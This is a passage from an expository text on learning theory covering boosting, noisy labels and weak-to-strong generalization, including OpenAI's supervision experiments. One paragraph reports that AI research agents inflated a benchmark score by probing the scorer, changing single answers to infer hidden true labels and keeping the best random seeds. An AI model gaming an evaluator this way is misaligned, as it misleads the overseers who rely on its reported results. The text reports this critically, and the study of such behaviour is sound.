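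A large margin helps because a small random sample of the rules, drawn in proportion to their votes, will then usually give the same answer as the full vote. A vote among thousands of rules therefore behaves like a vote among a few, and votes among a few rules form a much less rich class. If every training example has a margin of at least γ, a bound by Leo Breiman limits the error to order d ln(m/d) ln(m)/(γ²m), however many rules vote. Larsen and Ritzert point out that a slightly modified AdaBoost guarantees margins of at least γ/2.

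### How many labelled examples boosting takes

These arguments require more labelled examples for AdaBoost than the optimum of d/(γ²ε) + ln(1/δ)/ε. The standard analysis multiplies the first term by ln(1/(εγ)) and ln(d/(εγ)). For an edge γ of 0.1, a target error ε of 1% and d = 2, the product of the two logarithms is about 50, though the constants in such bounds are too uncertain to predict how many examples AdaBoost would need.

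Larsen and Ritzert were the first to reach the optimum. Their algorithm builds many overlapping subsets of the training data, runs the modified AdaBoost on each and takes a majority vote of the results. The final rule is a majority of majorities, as in Schapire's original construction. The algorithm requires a lot of computation because the number of subsets grows as m to the power of about 0.79, where m is the number of training examples. A million examples would require about 57,000 runs.

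They also proved that for some classes no method can reduce the number of examples by more than a constant factor. This holds even for a method that has unlimited computing time and is given the class and the exact distribution D. The only information it lacks is which function in the class produces the true labels, and it can get that only from labelled examples.

In 2023, Høgsgaard and colleagues proved that AdaBoost falls short of the optimum for some weak learners by at least a factor of ln(1/ε), so the gap is not just an artifact of the standard analysis. Their proof relies on AdaBoost giving every training example some weight in every round, which lets a weak learner identify the cases missing from the training set. The weak learner they construct always returns a rule with the required edge on the weighted examples, but each of its rules is wrong slightly more than half the time on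 a fixed group of the missing cases. These mistakes accumulate, and the final vote is wrong on a substantial share of that group.

This weak learner meets the definition because it has an edge on every distribution it receives, but it is a worst case built for the proof. There is no reason to expect an ordinary weak learner, such as one that fits small decision trees, to single out unseen cases in this way.

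Høgsgaard, Larsen and Mathiasen (2024) give a much simpler repair in *The Many Faces of Optimal Weak-to-Strong Learning*. They split the training data into five equal parts, run AdaBoost on each and take the majority vote of the five resulting classifiers. They proved that the expected error of this vote is optimal up to a constant factor. The guarantee covers only the average over training sets, not the chance of drawing one that leads to high error.

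The five runs share no examples, so their errors on a given new case are independent over the draw of the training data. If a single run gets a case wrong with probability 0.1, at least three of the five do with probability 0.009. The vote doesn't help much with cases that a run gets wrong about half the time, so the proof also has to show that such cases are rare. It bounds the share of the distribution made up of cases with error probability near p by about d/(γ²mp²). The vote gets each of these cases wrong with probability of order p³, so they add at most about pd/(γ²m) to the error. Summing over p = 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on gives an error of order d/(γ²m).

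The three researchers conjecture that three parts would be enough. In a pilot comparison, the five-part majority seemed to perform best on large data sets. On small ones, running AdaBoost on several random resamples of the data and taking a majority vote gave the best results.

### What boosting requires

The guarantee for a boosted rule rests on these conditions:

- Every training example has a true label, and the algorithm can consult it in every round.
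- The algorithm can train the weak learner again on any weighting of the examples, and gets back a rule with an edge on that weighting each time.
- The weak learner's rules come from a class of limited richness, and the number of labelled examples is large enough for that richness and for the size of the edge.
- New cases come from the same distribution as the training examples.

A judge who always gives the same verdicts fails the second condition. After the first round, those verdicts have an error of exactly 1/2, so their vote is ln(1) = 0 and the weights stop changing.

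A learner that can return many different rules may fail it too. Suppose a third make of bracket has two bolts and breaks if exactly one of them is loose. Each rule the program can return depends on at most one bolt. In the workshop's stock, both bolts are tight on 40% of the brackets, only the left is loose on 20%, only the right is loose on 20%, and both are loose on 20%. The rule "always holds" is right 60% of the time, so it has an edge of 0.1.

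Suppose AdaBoost starts with that rule and has the true outcomes as labels. The best available edges in the next three rounds are 0.083, 0.086 and 0.015. The weights are approaching 25% on each of the four combinations, and at equal weights every available rule is wrong exactly half the time. The vote ends up right only when both bolts are tight, which is 40% of the stock, so AdaBoost has lowered accuracy from 60% to 40% even with correct labels.

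*A Primal-Dual Convergence Analysis of Boosting* (Telgarsky, 2011) describes what goes wrong in such cases using the *hard core* of a training set, which is the largest set of examples that can be weighted so that no available rule is correlated with the labels. For the brackets with two bolts, the hard core contains all four combinations. The hard core is empty exactly when the weak-learning assumption holds on the training set, which is also exactly when some weighted vote of the available rules gets every training example right.

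Therefore, if for every weighting of the examples some rule has a positive edge, the right combination of rules exists, and boosting finds it efficiently. If no such combination exists, repeated reweighting leads to the hard core.

A hard core can also make up only part of the data. AdaBoost then improves steadily on the other examples but gets stuck on the hard core. AdaBoost can be thought of as minimising the exponential loss, a smooth penalty for wrong or narrowly correct votes. Telgarsky shows that when the hard core is empty, the number of rounds needed to come within ε of the lowest possible loss grows only as ln(1/ε). When the hard core covers part of the data, his bound on the number of rounds grows as 1/ε.

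The simplest hard core is two identical brackets with opposite recorded outcomes. With half the weight on each, every rule has an error of 1/2. Wrong labels can produce such pairs, which is one reason boosting has trouble with noisy labels.

The weak learner needs an edge over random guessing only on the weightings that AdaBoost produces, and the weighted error in each round shows whether it had one. An error that rises towards 1/2 suggests that the weak learner has run out of useful rules. This check again depends on true labels, without which a stalled run could look the same as one that is still improving.

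### More than two possible answers

When a question has k possible answers, random guessing is right with probability 1/k. *Multiclass Boosting* (Brukhim, Daniely and colleagues, 2023) shows with a small example that a weak learner can beat 1/k by some edge and still be too weak to boost.

With three possible answers, a weak learner can beat random guessing on every weighting of the training examples and still be impossible to boost to perfect accuracy. Suppose three examples, a, b and c, have correct answers 1, 2 and 3, and the weak learner has two rules. Both answer 3 on c. One answers 1 on both a and b, and the other answers 2 on both. However the examples are weighted, the better rule is right on c and on the heavier of a and b, so its accuracy is at least 1/2, while random guessing gets 1/3. But both rules give a and b the same answer, so any combination of them does too. The final rule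 is wrong on at least one of the two, and with equal weights its accuracy is at most 2/3.

When a question has two possible answers, a learner beats chance only if it can tell the right one from the wrong one. With more answers, it can beat chance just by ruling out those that are obviously wrong. On a four-option test, a model that always eliminates two wrong options and guesses between the other two scores 50%, twice the chance rate, even though it cannot tell which of those two is right.

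Brukhim and colleagues therefore require the learner to beat random guessing on every list of candidate answers. Each training example comes with a list of k candidates that includes the correct answer, and the learner must return a rule that is right with probability at least 1/k + γ. It must do so for every k from two upwards, every choice of lists and every weighting of the examples. The learner in the earlier example fails at k = 2, because with the list {1, 2} and equal weight on a and b, both of its rules are right exactly half the time.

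Their algorithm uses the weaker kind of edge to shorten the lists. If a learner beats 1/k on every weighting, boosting it produces rules that together give the correct answer more than an average share of their votes. The answer with the smallest share must therefore be wrong, and the algorithm can remove it. It can't just choose the answer with the largest share, since a wrong answer may have more votes than the correct one. A first pass reduces the candidates for each example to about 1/γ, so an edge γ of 0.1 leaves roughly ten. Further passes reduce them to two, and ordinary boosting chooses between those.

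The number of examples the method needs and the number of times it calls the weak learner don't depend on how many answers were possible at the start. This sets it apart from earlier methods. Some turned the task into many yes/no questions of the form "is this the right answer for this case?", which added complexity. Others required the weak learner to minimise a specially designed loss rather than its number of mistakes, and assumed that the true labelling belonged to a known class. Brukhim and colleagues also note an earlier proof that a broad family of boosting algorithms needs resources that grow with the number of possible answers, but their method falls outside that family.

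### Language models as weak learners

A language model can serve as the weak learner if its answers change with the labelled examples it receives. Manikandan, Jiang and Kolter tried this on tabular data in *Language Models are Weak Learners* (2023). They converted each row into a short description in words and sampled labelled rows according to the boosting weights. The model wrote a summary of the sample, which then served as the prompt for classifying other rows. Each round used a new sample to produce a new summary, and the final classifier combined the results by boosting.

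Boosting a language model did better than giving it a few labelled examples directly. In some settings, it also did better than boosted decision trees, most clearly on small data sets. This may be because a language model already has information from its training text about what a column records, such as blood pressure, while a decision tree has only the numbers in the table.

The model did not change between rounds, but the procedure differs from asking a fixed judge repeatedly. The selection of labelled rows in the prompt changed each round. The labels came from the table and determined which rows gained weight and how large a vote each summary received.

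No theorem guarantees that a prompted model will do better than random guessing on every weighting of the examples. Each round shifts weight toward the examples that earlier summaries got wrong, and these may be the ones where the model's background knowledge is misleading. Whether a new summary corrects those mistakes depends on how far the labelled examples in the prompt can override that knowledge. Later theory extends the idea to training a language model itself, but it still relies on an outside source that answers some fraction of any set of prompts correctly.

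## Learning a rule more accurate than its noisy labels

Boosting relies on true labels. Suppose the workshop has only the verdicts of an inspector who is right 70% of the time. If his mistakes are random, a program can still use his verdicts to learn a rule that is right 99% of the time, even if he inspects each bracket only once.

### Random label errors

Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, analysed the simplest kind of label error, *random classification noise*. Each true label is flipped independently with the same probability η, which is below 1/2. The cases still come from the distribution D.

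A rule with true error e can disagree with a noisy label in two ways. Either the rule is wrong and the label is right, which has probability e(1 − η), or the rule is right and the label is wrong, which has probability (1 − e)η. The total rate of disagreement is

η + (1 − 2η)e

With η = 0.3, the true rule disagrees with 30% of the labels, a rule with 10% error disagrees with 34%, and a coin flip disagrees with 50%. Because 1 − 2η is positive, a rule's disagreement with the labels rises with its true error, so the true rule still fits the noisy labels best. Anyone who tested the true rule against the inspector's verdicts would measure 70% accuracy, even though the rule is always right.

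ERM therefore works without modification, but it needs more data. Noise narrows the gap in disagreement between the true rule and a rule with error ε from ε to (1 − 2η)ε, and chance fluctuations in the sample must be small enough not to hide it. If the class contains N rules, Hoeffding's inequality shows that

2 ln(2N/δ)/(ε²(1 − 2η)²)

examples are enough. Sampling error falls with the square root of the number of examples, so a gap that is 0.4 times as wide takes 1/0.4² = 6.25 times as much data. That is the cost of a noise rate of 30%. At 10% the factor is about 1.6, at 40% it is 25, and at 49% it is 2,500.

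If a label is right with probability 1/2 + γ, then 1 − 2η = 2γ, so the number of examples grows as 1/γ², as the number of votes did. The same factor applies to infinite classes. *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise* shows that, up to logarithmic factors, on the order of d/(ε(1 − 2η)²) examples suffice for ERM on a class of VC dimension d.

The program doesn't have to know η, because the lowest disagreement rate of any rule in the class is a good estimate of it. Angluin and Laird give a procedure that first guesses an upper bound of 1/4 and, if the data are inconsistent with it, tries 3/8, 7/16 and so on, drawing more examples each time. The program still has to assume that η is below 1/2. At 1/2 the labels contain no information about the rule. Above 1/2 they fit the opposite of the true rule better, and if the class contains both rules, we can't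 tell from the data which is true, the same ambiguity that the agreement rates between judges left.

### Why one label per example is enough

Voting makes a single verdict reliable by repeating the judgment. Here the learned rule becomes more reliable even though the verdicts on individual brackets do not. We can see how this works with thresholds.

Suppose k tests lie between a wrong cut and the true critical load. The wrong cut and the true one make opposite predictions on those k tests and the same predictions on all the others, so only those k labels affect which cut fits better. At η = 0.3, each of them agrees with the true cut with probability 0.7. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that the wrong cut fits at least as well as the true one is at most exp(−k(1 − 2η)²/2), or exp(−0.08k).

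Adding up these chances for all the cuts on both sides shows that, with 99% probability, the best-fitting cut lies within about 100 tests of the true one, however many tests there are in total. The error is therefore at most about 10% of the loads with 1,000 tests, 1% with 10,000, and 0.1% with 100,000.

The program can be more accurate than its labels because every rule it can choose has a single critical load, so it can use all the inspector's verdicts together to estimate that load. If it could give any answer at any load, a label at 0.6 tonnes would give no information about the right answer at 0.61 tonnes. With one label per load, the program could then do no better than copy the labels, and it would be right 70% of the time.

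### Learning from statistics

Angluin and Laird proved that finding the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels is NP-complete, and so probably infeasible for large problems, even for rules as simple as "yes if all of these switches are on". They avoided this search for some classes of rules by testing each condition in a rule separately.

Kearns's *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning from Statistical Queries* (1998) turned this idea into a general method. A *statistical query* is a request for the probability that a random labelled example has some property, and the answer may be off by up to a stated tolerance. An algorithm that learns from such queries uses only estimates from large samples, never individual examples.

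Random noise distorts these estimates in a predictable way. Suppose the algorithm estimates the share of brackets that hold at loads above 0.5 tonnes, and the true share is 80%. With η = 0.3, the share of "held" labels is 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 62%. Subtracting 0.3 and dividing by 0.4 recovers the 80%. The division also multiplies sampling error by 2.5, and offsetting that again takes 6.25 times as much data. For a more complicated query, Kearns separates out the cases in which the label affects the answer and corrects only those.

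So if an efficient algorithm can learn a class from statistical queries, an efficient algorithm can also learn it from labels with random noise at any rate below 1/2. Kearns found that this covers almost every class then known to be efficiently learnable from clean labels.

Parity rules are the notable exception. One example is the bracket that breaks if exactly one of its two bolts is loose. A larger bracket might have a hundred bolts and break if an odd number of bolts in some unknown group are loose. An efficient algorithm can learn such rules from clean labels, but Kearns proved that no efficient algorithm can learn them from statistical queries, and he knew of none that tolerated noise. ERM would find the right group from a modest number of noisy labels, but it might have to try every possible group.

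Noise can also make efficient algorithms need more data than the problem itself requires. Wang, Zarifis and their co-authors studied rules that separate two kinds of cases by a flat boundary with a gap around it. With random noise, the number of examples the problem requires grows as 1/ε, but they give evidence that the number efficient algorithms need grows as 1/ε².

### Errors that depend on the case

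People who label data make more mistakes on some cases than on others. *Boosting in the Presence of Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a handwritten "e", which is easier to mistake for an "a" than a printed capital is for another letter. In *Massart noise*, each case x has its own unknown probability η(x) of a wrong label. These probabilities can vary in any way, but none exceeds a bound η below 1/2.

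The true rule still fits the noisy labels best, because a wrong answer on case x raises the chance of disagreeing with its label from η(x) to 1 − η(x), an increase of at least 1 − 2η. With enough data and computing time, a program can therefore get arbitrarily close to perfect accuracy.

Efficient algorithms have more trouble, because they can no longer subtract a single noise rate from an estimate. For rules with a flat boundary, the best efficient method that Diakonikolas and colleagues cite disagrees with slightly more than a fraction η of the labels. The true rule disagrees with a fraction equal to the average of η(x), which can be far lower.

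If the labels are wrong more than half the time on some cases, the best-fitting rule is no longer the true one. Suppose loads are spread evenly between 0 and 1 tonne and the critical load is 0.9 tonnes. The inspector judges each bracket correctly with probability 1 − q, and otherwise follows an old manual that puts the critical load at 0.5 tonnes. His verdicts can be wrong only for loads between 0.5 and 0.9 tonnes, where they are wrong with probability q.

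| Source of the label errors | Labels that are right | Cut that ERM learns | Accuracy of that rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random flips, η = 0.4 | 60% | 0.9 | near 100% |
| Old manual, q = 0.49 | 80.4% | 0.9 | near 100% |
| Old manual, q = 0.51 | 79.6% | 0.5 | 60% |
| Old manual, q = 1 | 60% | 0.5 | 60% |

In the third row, the learned rule is less accurate than the labels it was trained on. In the last row, the errors make the labels match another rule in the class exactly, so ERM learns that rule. That rule agrees with every label, while the rule learned from random flips disagrees with 40% of its labels. A good fit to the labels is therefore no evidence that the rule is true.

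Labels that are 60% right lead to a nearly perfect rule in the first row and a 60% accurate one in the last, so the accuracy of the labels doesn't determine the accuracy of the rule either. The result depends on whether the errors follow a pattern that the learner can also represent. When a language model labels data for another model or for itself, some of its errors may be scattered and others may follow such a pattern.

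### Errors chosen to mislead

Valiant, who introduced PAC learning, also proposed a worst-case model of noise, called *malicious noise*. Each example is genuine with probability 1 − η. Otherwise, an adversary who knows the true rule and everything the program has done so far chooses both the case and its label.

Kearns and Li proved in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* that, for almost any class, a learner can reach an error of ε only if the noise rate η is below ε/(1 + ε). Equivalently, no learner can guarantee an error below η/(1 − η), however much data or computing time it has.

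A simplified version of their argument uses two rules that differ only at one load, which accounts for a quarter of all genuine tests. Suppose 20% of 1,000 examples come from the adversary. Of the 800 genuine tests, 200 are at that load and show the true outcome. The adversary's 200 examples all report the opposite outcome at the same load. Whichever rule is true, the data contain 200 brackets that held there and 200 that broke. Any fixed answer for that load is wrong under one of the two rules, and the error on genuine tests is then 25%, which is 0.2/0.8.

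ERM comes close to this limit, but the number of examples needed grows steeply as the noise rate approaches it. According to *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound*, any algorithm needs at least on the order of ε/Δ² + d/Δ examples when the noise rate is Δ below ε/(1 + ε).

A program that flips a coin at the disputed load is wrong on only 12.5% of cases under either rule. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) proved that coin flips can halve the error for every class of finite VC dimension d, to ½ · η/(1 − η). The question had been open since 1999, when the best known method with a reasonable sample size reduced the error only to 6/7 of the limit for fixed rules. Blanc's algorithm needs on the order of d/ε² examples to come within ε of the optimum. It combines majority votes, each among at most seven rules from the class.

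Random noise limits the program as much as malicious noise does when the program receives only one kind of example. If it sees only brackets labeled "held", a load may appear rarely because brackets hold at it but the workshop seldom tests it, or because brackets break at it and the labels are wrong. Kearns and Li showed that for most classes the rate of random noise must then also stay below ε/(1 + ε), if the program knows only an upper bound on that rate.

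In the *agnostic* setting, a learner aims only to fit the labels nearly as well as the best rule in the class does. This setting also covers the case where a true rule produces the labels and an adversary then changes a share η of them.

A rule that fits the labels this well can still have a larger error against the truth. The true rule disagrees with a share η of the labels, and the ERM rule disagrees with at most that share. If they disagree with different labels, the two rules can differ on a share 2η of cases. This can happen with the old manual when q is exactly 0.5. The labels are then wrong on 20% of loads, cuts at 0.5 and 0.9 fit them equally well, and ERM may choose the one that is wrong on 40%. A program that answered at random on loads between the two cuts would be wrong on 20%. Blanc proved that a randomised rule can always limit the error to about η.

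| How the labels go wrong | Lowest error against the truth that any program can guarantee | The same for η = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Random flips at rate η | approaches 0 | 0% |
| Massart noise with bound η | approaches 0 | 0% |
| An adversary supplies a share η of the examples | η/(1 − η), or half that with coin flips | 11.1%, or 5.6% |
| An adversary flips labels on a share η of cases | 2η, or η with coin flips | 20%, or 10% |

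At the same rate of corruption, the adversary who can only flip labels does more damage than the malicious adversary because he picks which labels to corrupt. Each flip replaces a true label with a false one in a disputed case. The malicious adversary has more freedom in what he inserts, but the genuine examples he replaces are chosen at random.

The higher figures for fixed rules depend on some individual cases coming up often. Blanc shows that if every case is rare, a program can make its random choices once, in advance, and the resulting fixed rule will have about the same error.

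Blanc also studied an adversary who sees the whole training set and can then replace any share η of it, changing loads as well as labels. The lowest achievable error is then 1.5η with coin flips, but it falls to η if the program knows the distribution D. A large enough sample of genuine loads without outcomes can substitute for D, because it shows how often each load occurs, even though it doesn't show which brackets hold.

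In all these models the errors come from outside the learner, but *Learning from Synthetic Data* (Amin, Bie and colleagues, 2026) studies errors that come from the learner's own earlier outputs.

### What label noise does to boosting

When some labels are false, an accurate rule gets those examples "wrong", so AdaBoost's reweighting concentrates on the errors in the data.

Suppose ten of 100 training labels are false, and the weak learner returns the true rule in the first round. The rule's weighted error is 0.1. After the update, the ten false labels carry half the total weight. The weight on each false label rises from 0.01 to 0.05, while the weight on each correct label falls to about 0.006. The true rule's weighted error is now 0.5, so it has no edge. The weak learner can only gain an edge by fitting some of the false labels.

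A gentler penalty for mistakes does not in general protect boosting from noisy labels if the penalty is still convex. AdaBoost, which minimises the exponential loss, is one of the *convex potential boosters*. These algorithms add up a penalty over the training examples and adjust the vote to reduce the total. Because the penalty is convex, its slope never decreases as the vote contradicts a label more decisively. The penalty therefore never levels off, and an example keeps influencing the vote however clearly the other data contradict its label. Long and Servedio proved in 2010 that convex potential boosters cannot in general cope even with random classification noise, and Diakonikolas and colleagues cite this result as a limit on the whole approach.

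According to the same paper, Kalai and Servedio had already built a booster in 2003 that tolerates random noise. It produces a flow chart, in which each weak rule's answer determines which rule to consult next, instead of a single vote. Its error can come close to the noise rate η. They also proved, under a cryptographic assumption, that no efficient booster can do better if it treats the weak learner as a black box, only supplying examples and receiving rules.

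This restriction means that if the inspector is right 70% of the time, black-box boosting can at best produce a rule that is also right about 70% of the time, no more accurate than his verdicts. ERM on the same verdicts can approach 100% accuracy, given enough verdicts and computing time.

The limit no longer applies when the weak learner works from statistical queries and the booster can answer them directly. Yu and Zhou mention an earlier proof that weak and strong learnability are equivalent for statistical-query algorithms. The booster can answer the queries with estimates corrected for noise, instead of passing on noisy examples. By Kearns's theorem, the combined rule can then reach any accuracy despite random noise.

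### Boosting with a cap on the weights

Diakonikolas and colleagues built the first efficient booster for Massart noise. They require more of the weak learner than AdaBoost does. The learner must have an edge even on noisy labels, for every distribution of cases and every pattern of flips with rates below 1/2 − α, for a small constant α. Given such a learner, their algorithm needs on the order of ln²(1/η)/γ² rounds to reach an error just above η, measured against the noisy labels.

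The algorithm uses *smooth boosting*, which prevents any single example from gaining too much weight. In AdaBoost, an example's weight grows exponentially with the strength of the vote against its label. In this algorithm, the weight is 1 whenever the vote contradicts the label, however strongly, and falls below 1 only as the vote for the label grows.

The cap isn't enough by itself. Suppose a case's label is wrong 10% of the time, and the vote already favours the right answer strongly enough to reduce the weight of a correct label to 1/9. Correct labels then have a total weight of 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.1, and wrong ones have 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. Because the totals are equal, the weighted labels give the weak learner no information about the right answer. The algorithm therefore sets aside all examples of a case, whatever their labels, before the vote becomes this decisive. From time to time it compares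 the vote with the labels of the examples it has set aside. If the vote disagrees with noticeably more than a fraction η of them, those examples return to training.

Diakonikolas and colleagues also proved that no efficient black-box booster can do substantially better, assuming some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. This holds even if only a small share of cases have any label noise.

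Suppose 10% of brackets truly break. Nearly all labels are correct, but a small group of sound brackets, which no efficient test can pick out, are labeled "broke" 10% of the time. A weak learner can keep returning "always holds", which is right about 90% of the time but gives no information about which brackets break. To make that rule no better than chance, the booster has to give "broke" labels nine times as much weight as "held" labels. In the noisy group, the false labels then weigh 0.1 × 9 = 0.9, the same as the true ones, so the noise rate there is 50% and the weak learner no longer has to return a useful rule. The booster cannot get its error below about 10%, although almost every label is correct.

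### Agnostic boosting

Agnostic boosting makes no assumption about the noise, but it requires a different kind of weak learner. *Sample-Near-Optimal Agnostic Boosting with Improved Running Time* (da Cunha, Høgsgaard and Paudice, 2026) states the requirement in terms of *correlation*, which is a rule's accuracy minus its error rate. On every distribution of labelled examples, the weak learner must return a rule whose correlation is at least γ₀ times that of the best rule in the class, minus a small allowance ε₀.

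If the best rule agrees with 80% of the labels, its correlation with them is 0.6. With γ₀ = 0.5 and ε₀ = 0.05, the weak learner must reach a correlation of 0.25, which means agreeing with 62.5% of the labels. If the best rule is no better than chance, the weak learner doesn't have to beat chance either. Boosting such a weak learner produces a rule whose rate of disagreement with the labels is within ε of the best rule's.

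Research since 2024 has greatly reduced the number of labels this takes. Leaving aside constants, logarithms and the richness of the weak learner's rules, da Cunha and colleagues give these figures:

- A method that Kalai and Kanade published in 2009 needs 1/(γ₀⁴ε⁴) labelled examples.
- Ghai and Singh reduced this to 1/(γ₀³ε³) in 2024.
- In 2025, Ghai and Singh needed only 1/(γ₀²ε²) labelled examples, together with 1/(γ₀³ε³) unlabelled ones.

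For γ₀ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, these formulas give a trillion labels for the first method, a billion for the second and a million for the third, which also uses a billion unlabelled examples. Unlabelled examples can replace some labelled ones because part of what a learner must estimate depends only on which cases are common. As Yu and Zhou note, any statistical query can be split into one query about how a rule's answers correlate with the labels and another that doesn't involve the labels.

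da Cunha, Høgsgaard and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Agnostic Boosting*, reached 1/(γ₀²ε²) without unlabelled data, by reducing the problem to the noise-free case and then selecting among the resulting rules by their margins. They also proved that no agnostic booster can need substantially fewer labels. But their algorithm calls the weak learner a number of times that grows exponentially with the number of examples.

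The 2026 algorithm keeps the same label requirement and makes the number of calls to the weak learner polynomial, but it is still far from practical. If the weak learner trains on m₀ examples at a time, the bound for a training set of n examples is on the order of n^(m₀ + 3) calls. A weak learner that needs only 20 examples could require on the order of n²³ calls.

The condition on the weak learner may be a greater obstacle than the number of labels. Diakonikolas and colleagues point out that even weak agnostic learning is computationally intractable for rules with a flat boundary, which are among the simplest in machine learning. An agnostic booster for that class would have no efficient weak learner to use. Where an efficient weak learner does exist, agnostic boosting still seeks the rule that best fits the labels, so if the inspector always follows the old manual, it converges on a critical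 load of 0.5 tonnes.

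## Learning from a weaker teacher

A weaker model's labeling errors are systematic. The model repeats a mistake whenever it labels the same case, and it tends to make similar mistakes on similar cases. Even so, a stronger model trained on the weaker model's labels is often more accurate than the weaker model itself.

### The original experiment

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, named this effect and measured it. They worked at OpenAI and wanted to know how well people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, so they put a small model in the place of the human supervisor. Their models all belonged to the GPT-4 family and had learned from the same text, but the largest had taken about ten million times as much computation to train as the smallest. The experiment has three steps:

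1. Fine-tune a small pretrained model on true labels, which means training it further on one task. This model is the weak teacher, and it labels a fresh set of examples.
2. Fine-tune a large pretrained model, the strong student, on the teacher's labels alone.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on true labels, to serve as a ceiling.

The *performance gap recovered* (PGR) is the student's gain over the teacher divided by the ceiling's gain over the teacher. If the teacher scores 60%, the ceiling 90% and the student 75%, the PGR is 0.5, or 50%.

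| Task | PGR with plain fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| 22 yes/no language tasks | Above 20% even for very weak teachers, often above 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest teachers, above 40% for some pairs of similar size |
| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | About 10%, almost never above 20% |

Recovery was poorest on the third task, which matters most for supervising chatbots because developers train them with *reward models* that make this kind of prediction.

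Burns and colleagues found remedies that helped on some tasks, but none that worked on all of them. On the language tasks, they added a term to the training objective that rewards the student for confident predictions, even when these contradict the teacher's labels. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. On chess, it helped to put two models of intermediate size between the teacher and the student, with each model training the next.

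The students often agreed with their teachers on more cases than the teachers got right, so they must have copied some of the teachers' errors. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy on the true labels often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have added 15 points to the PGR, but finding that moment requires true labels. Burns and colleagues expect a student with unlimited data to imitate its teacher perfectly, which would give a PGR of zero. With random label noise, by contrast, more labels bring the learned rule closer to the truth.

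They also pointed out that their set-up may make the problem look easier than it is. The student's pretraining text contained human answers to similar questions, so the knowledge it needed was already there. And a model trained on so much human writing may imitate a human supervisor's errors more easily than a small model's.

### Later tests

EleutherAI, a research group, replicated the basic effect in open models, finding it on all 21 language datasets it tried with Qwen1.5 0.5B and Llama 3 8B. Most changes to the training method did not help, and only a variant of the confidence term showed signs of a consistent benefit. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* reports that the gain depends heavily on how complementary the two models' knowledge is. This fits the earlier finding that a panel gains little from members who make the same mistakes.

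Some later methods have recovered nearly the whole gap. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) reports a PGR of up to 100% for some models on mathematics problems, with a two-stage method that improves the training labels and the questions. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used AI agents to search for better methods. Their teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, their student was Qwen3-4B-Base, and their main task again involved predicting which of two chat responses people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

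That result depended heavily on true labels. The agents never saw them directly, but they could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Some tried many random seeds and kept the best. Others changed a single answer and worked out its true label from whether the score rose. The final PGR therefore measures what a search guided by true labels can find, and a supervisor without those labels could not run that search.

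When Wen and colleagues tested how well the methods transferred, the best one also worked on mathematics and coding data, while a second worked on mathematics but failed on code. A third, which had reached 0.78, estimates how the teacher's error rate varies from case to case and corrects each label by combining it with the strong model's own untrained preference. It then trains the strong model on the corrected labels and repeats the estimate, much as Dawid and Skene did with human judges. On Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's production systems, this method gained half a point, within the noise. The strong model's own preferences on those data were too weak to correct many labels.

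### The misfit account

One explanation of the gain starts from what the student cannot learn. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, consider tasks where the answer is a number and measure error as the average squared difference from the truth. They call the average squared difference between student and teacher the *misfit*. Their theorem is

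student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit

The theorem requires the student to choose, from a class of functions, the one closest to the teacher's labels. The class must contain the true function and be *convex*, meaning that it contains every weighted average of any two of its members. Linear functions of fixed features form a convex class, so the theorem covers fine-tuning that changes only the last layer of a network.

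Suppose the workshop wants to predict how far a bracket bends. It uses loads of 1 and 2 tonnes equally often, and the true bends are 2 and 4 mm. The teacher ignores the load and always predicts 5 mm, so its squared errors are 9 and 1, an average of 5. The student's predictions must be proportional to the load, as the true bends are, so training sets only the number of millimetres per tonne. The value that best fits the teacher's labels is 3, which predicts 3 and 6 mm. The student's squared errors are 1 and 4, an average of 2.5. The misfit between the student's predictions and the teacher's labels is also 2.5, the average of 4 and 1, so the student's error equals the teacher's error minus the misfit.

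To prove the theorem, Charikar and colleagues treat each function as a point, with the average squared difference between two functions as the squared distance between the points. Let T be the teacher, S the student and F the truth. S is the point of the class nearest to T. Because the class is convex and contains both S and F, it contains the whole line segment between them. Moving from S a fraction t of the way to F changes the squared distance to T by

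−2t·E[(T − S)(F − S)] + t²·E[(F − S)²]

where E is the average over cases. If the first average were positive, a small enough step would bring the student closer to T, but S is already the closest point. So that average is zero or negative, which means that the angle at S between the directions to T and F is at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras's theorem, extended to obtuse angles, the squared distance from T to F is at least the sum of the other two squared distances. This is the stated inequality.

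The example also shows why each condition is needed. If the student could choose any straight line, including a flat one, it would match the teacher's 5 mm exactly, so both the misfit and the gain would be zero. If it could choose only between 2 and 3.5 mm per tonne, the class would still contain the truth but would no longer be convex. The student would choose 3.5, which is closer to the labels, and its error would be 5.6, worse than the teacher's. If the brackets really do bend 5 mm at both loads, the teacher is perfect. The student's predictions and the misfit are the same as before, but the misfit of 2.5 is now the student's error. The labels alone cannot distinguish this case from the original one, where the misfit is a gain because the true function is assumed to lie in the student's class.

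When Charikar and colleagues relax that assumption, the bound grows by a term of order √ε, where ε is the error of the best function in the class. Training on a finite number of labels adds further terms, which shrink slowly as that number grows. In their experiments, which trained only a final linear layer, the gain closely matched the misfit. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the theorem to cross-entropy, the usual measure of error for models that output probabilities. In its version for classes that are not convex, the student is a weighted average of k models from the class, which leaves an extra error that vanishes as k grows.

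### The expansion account

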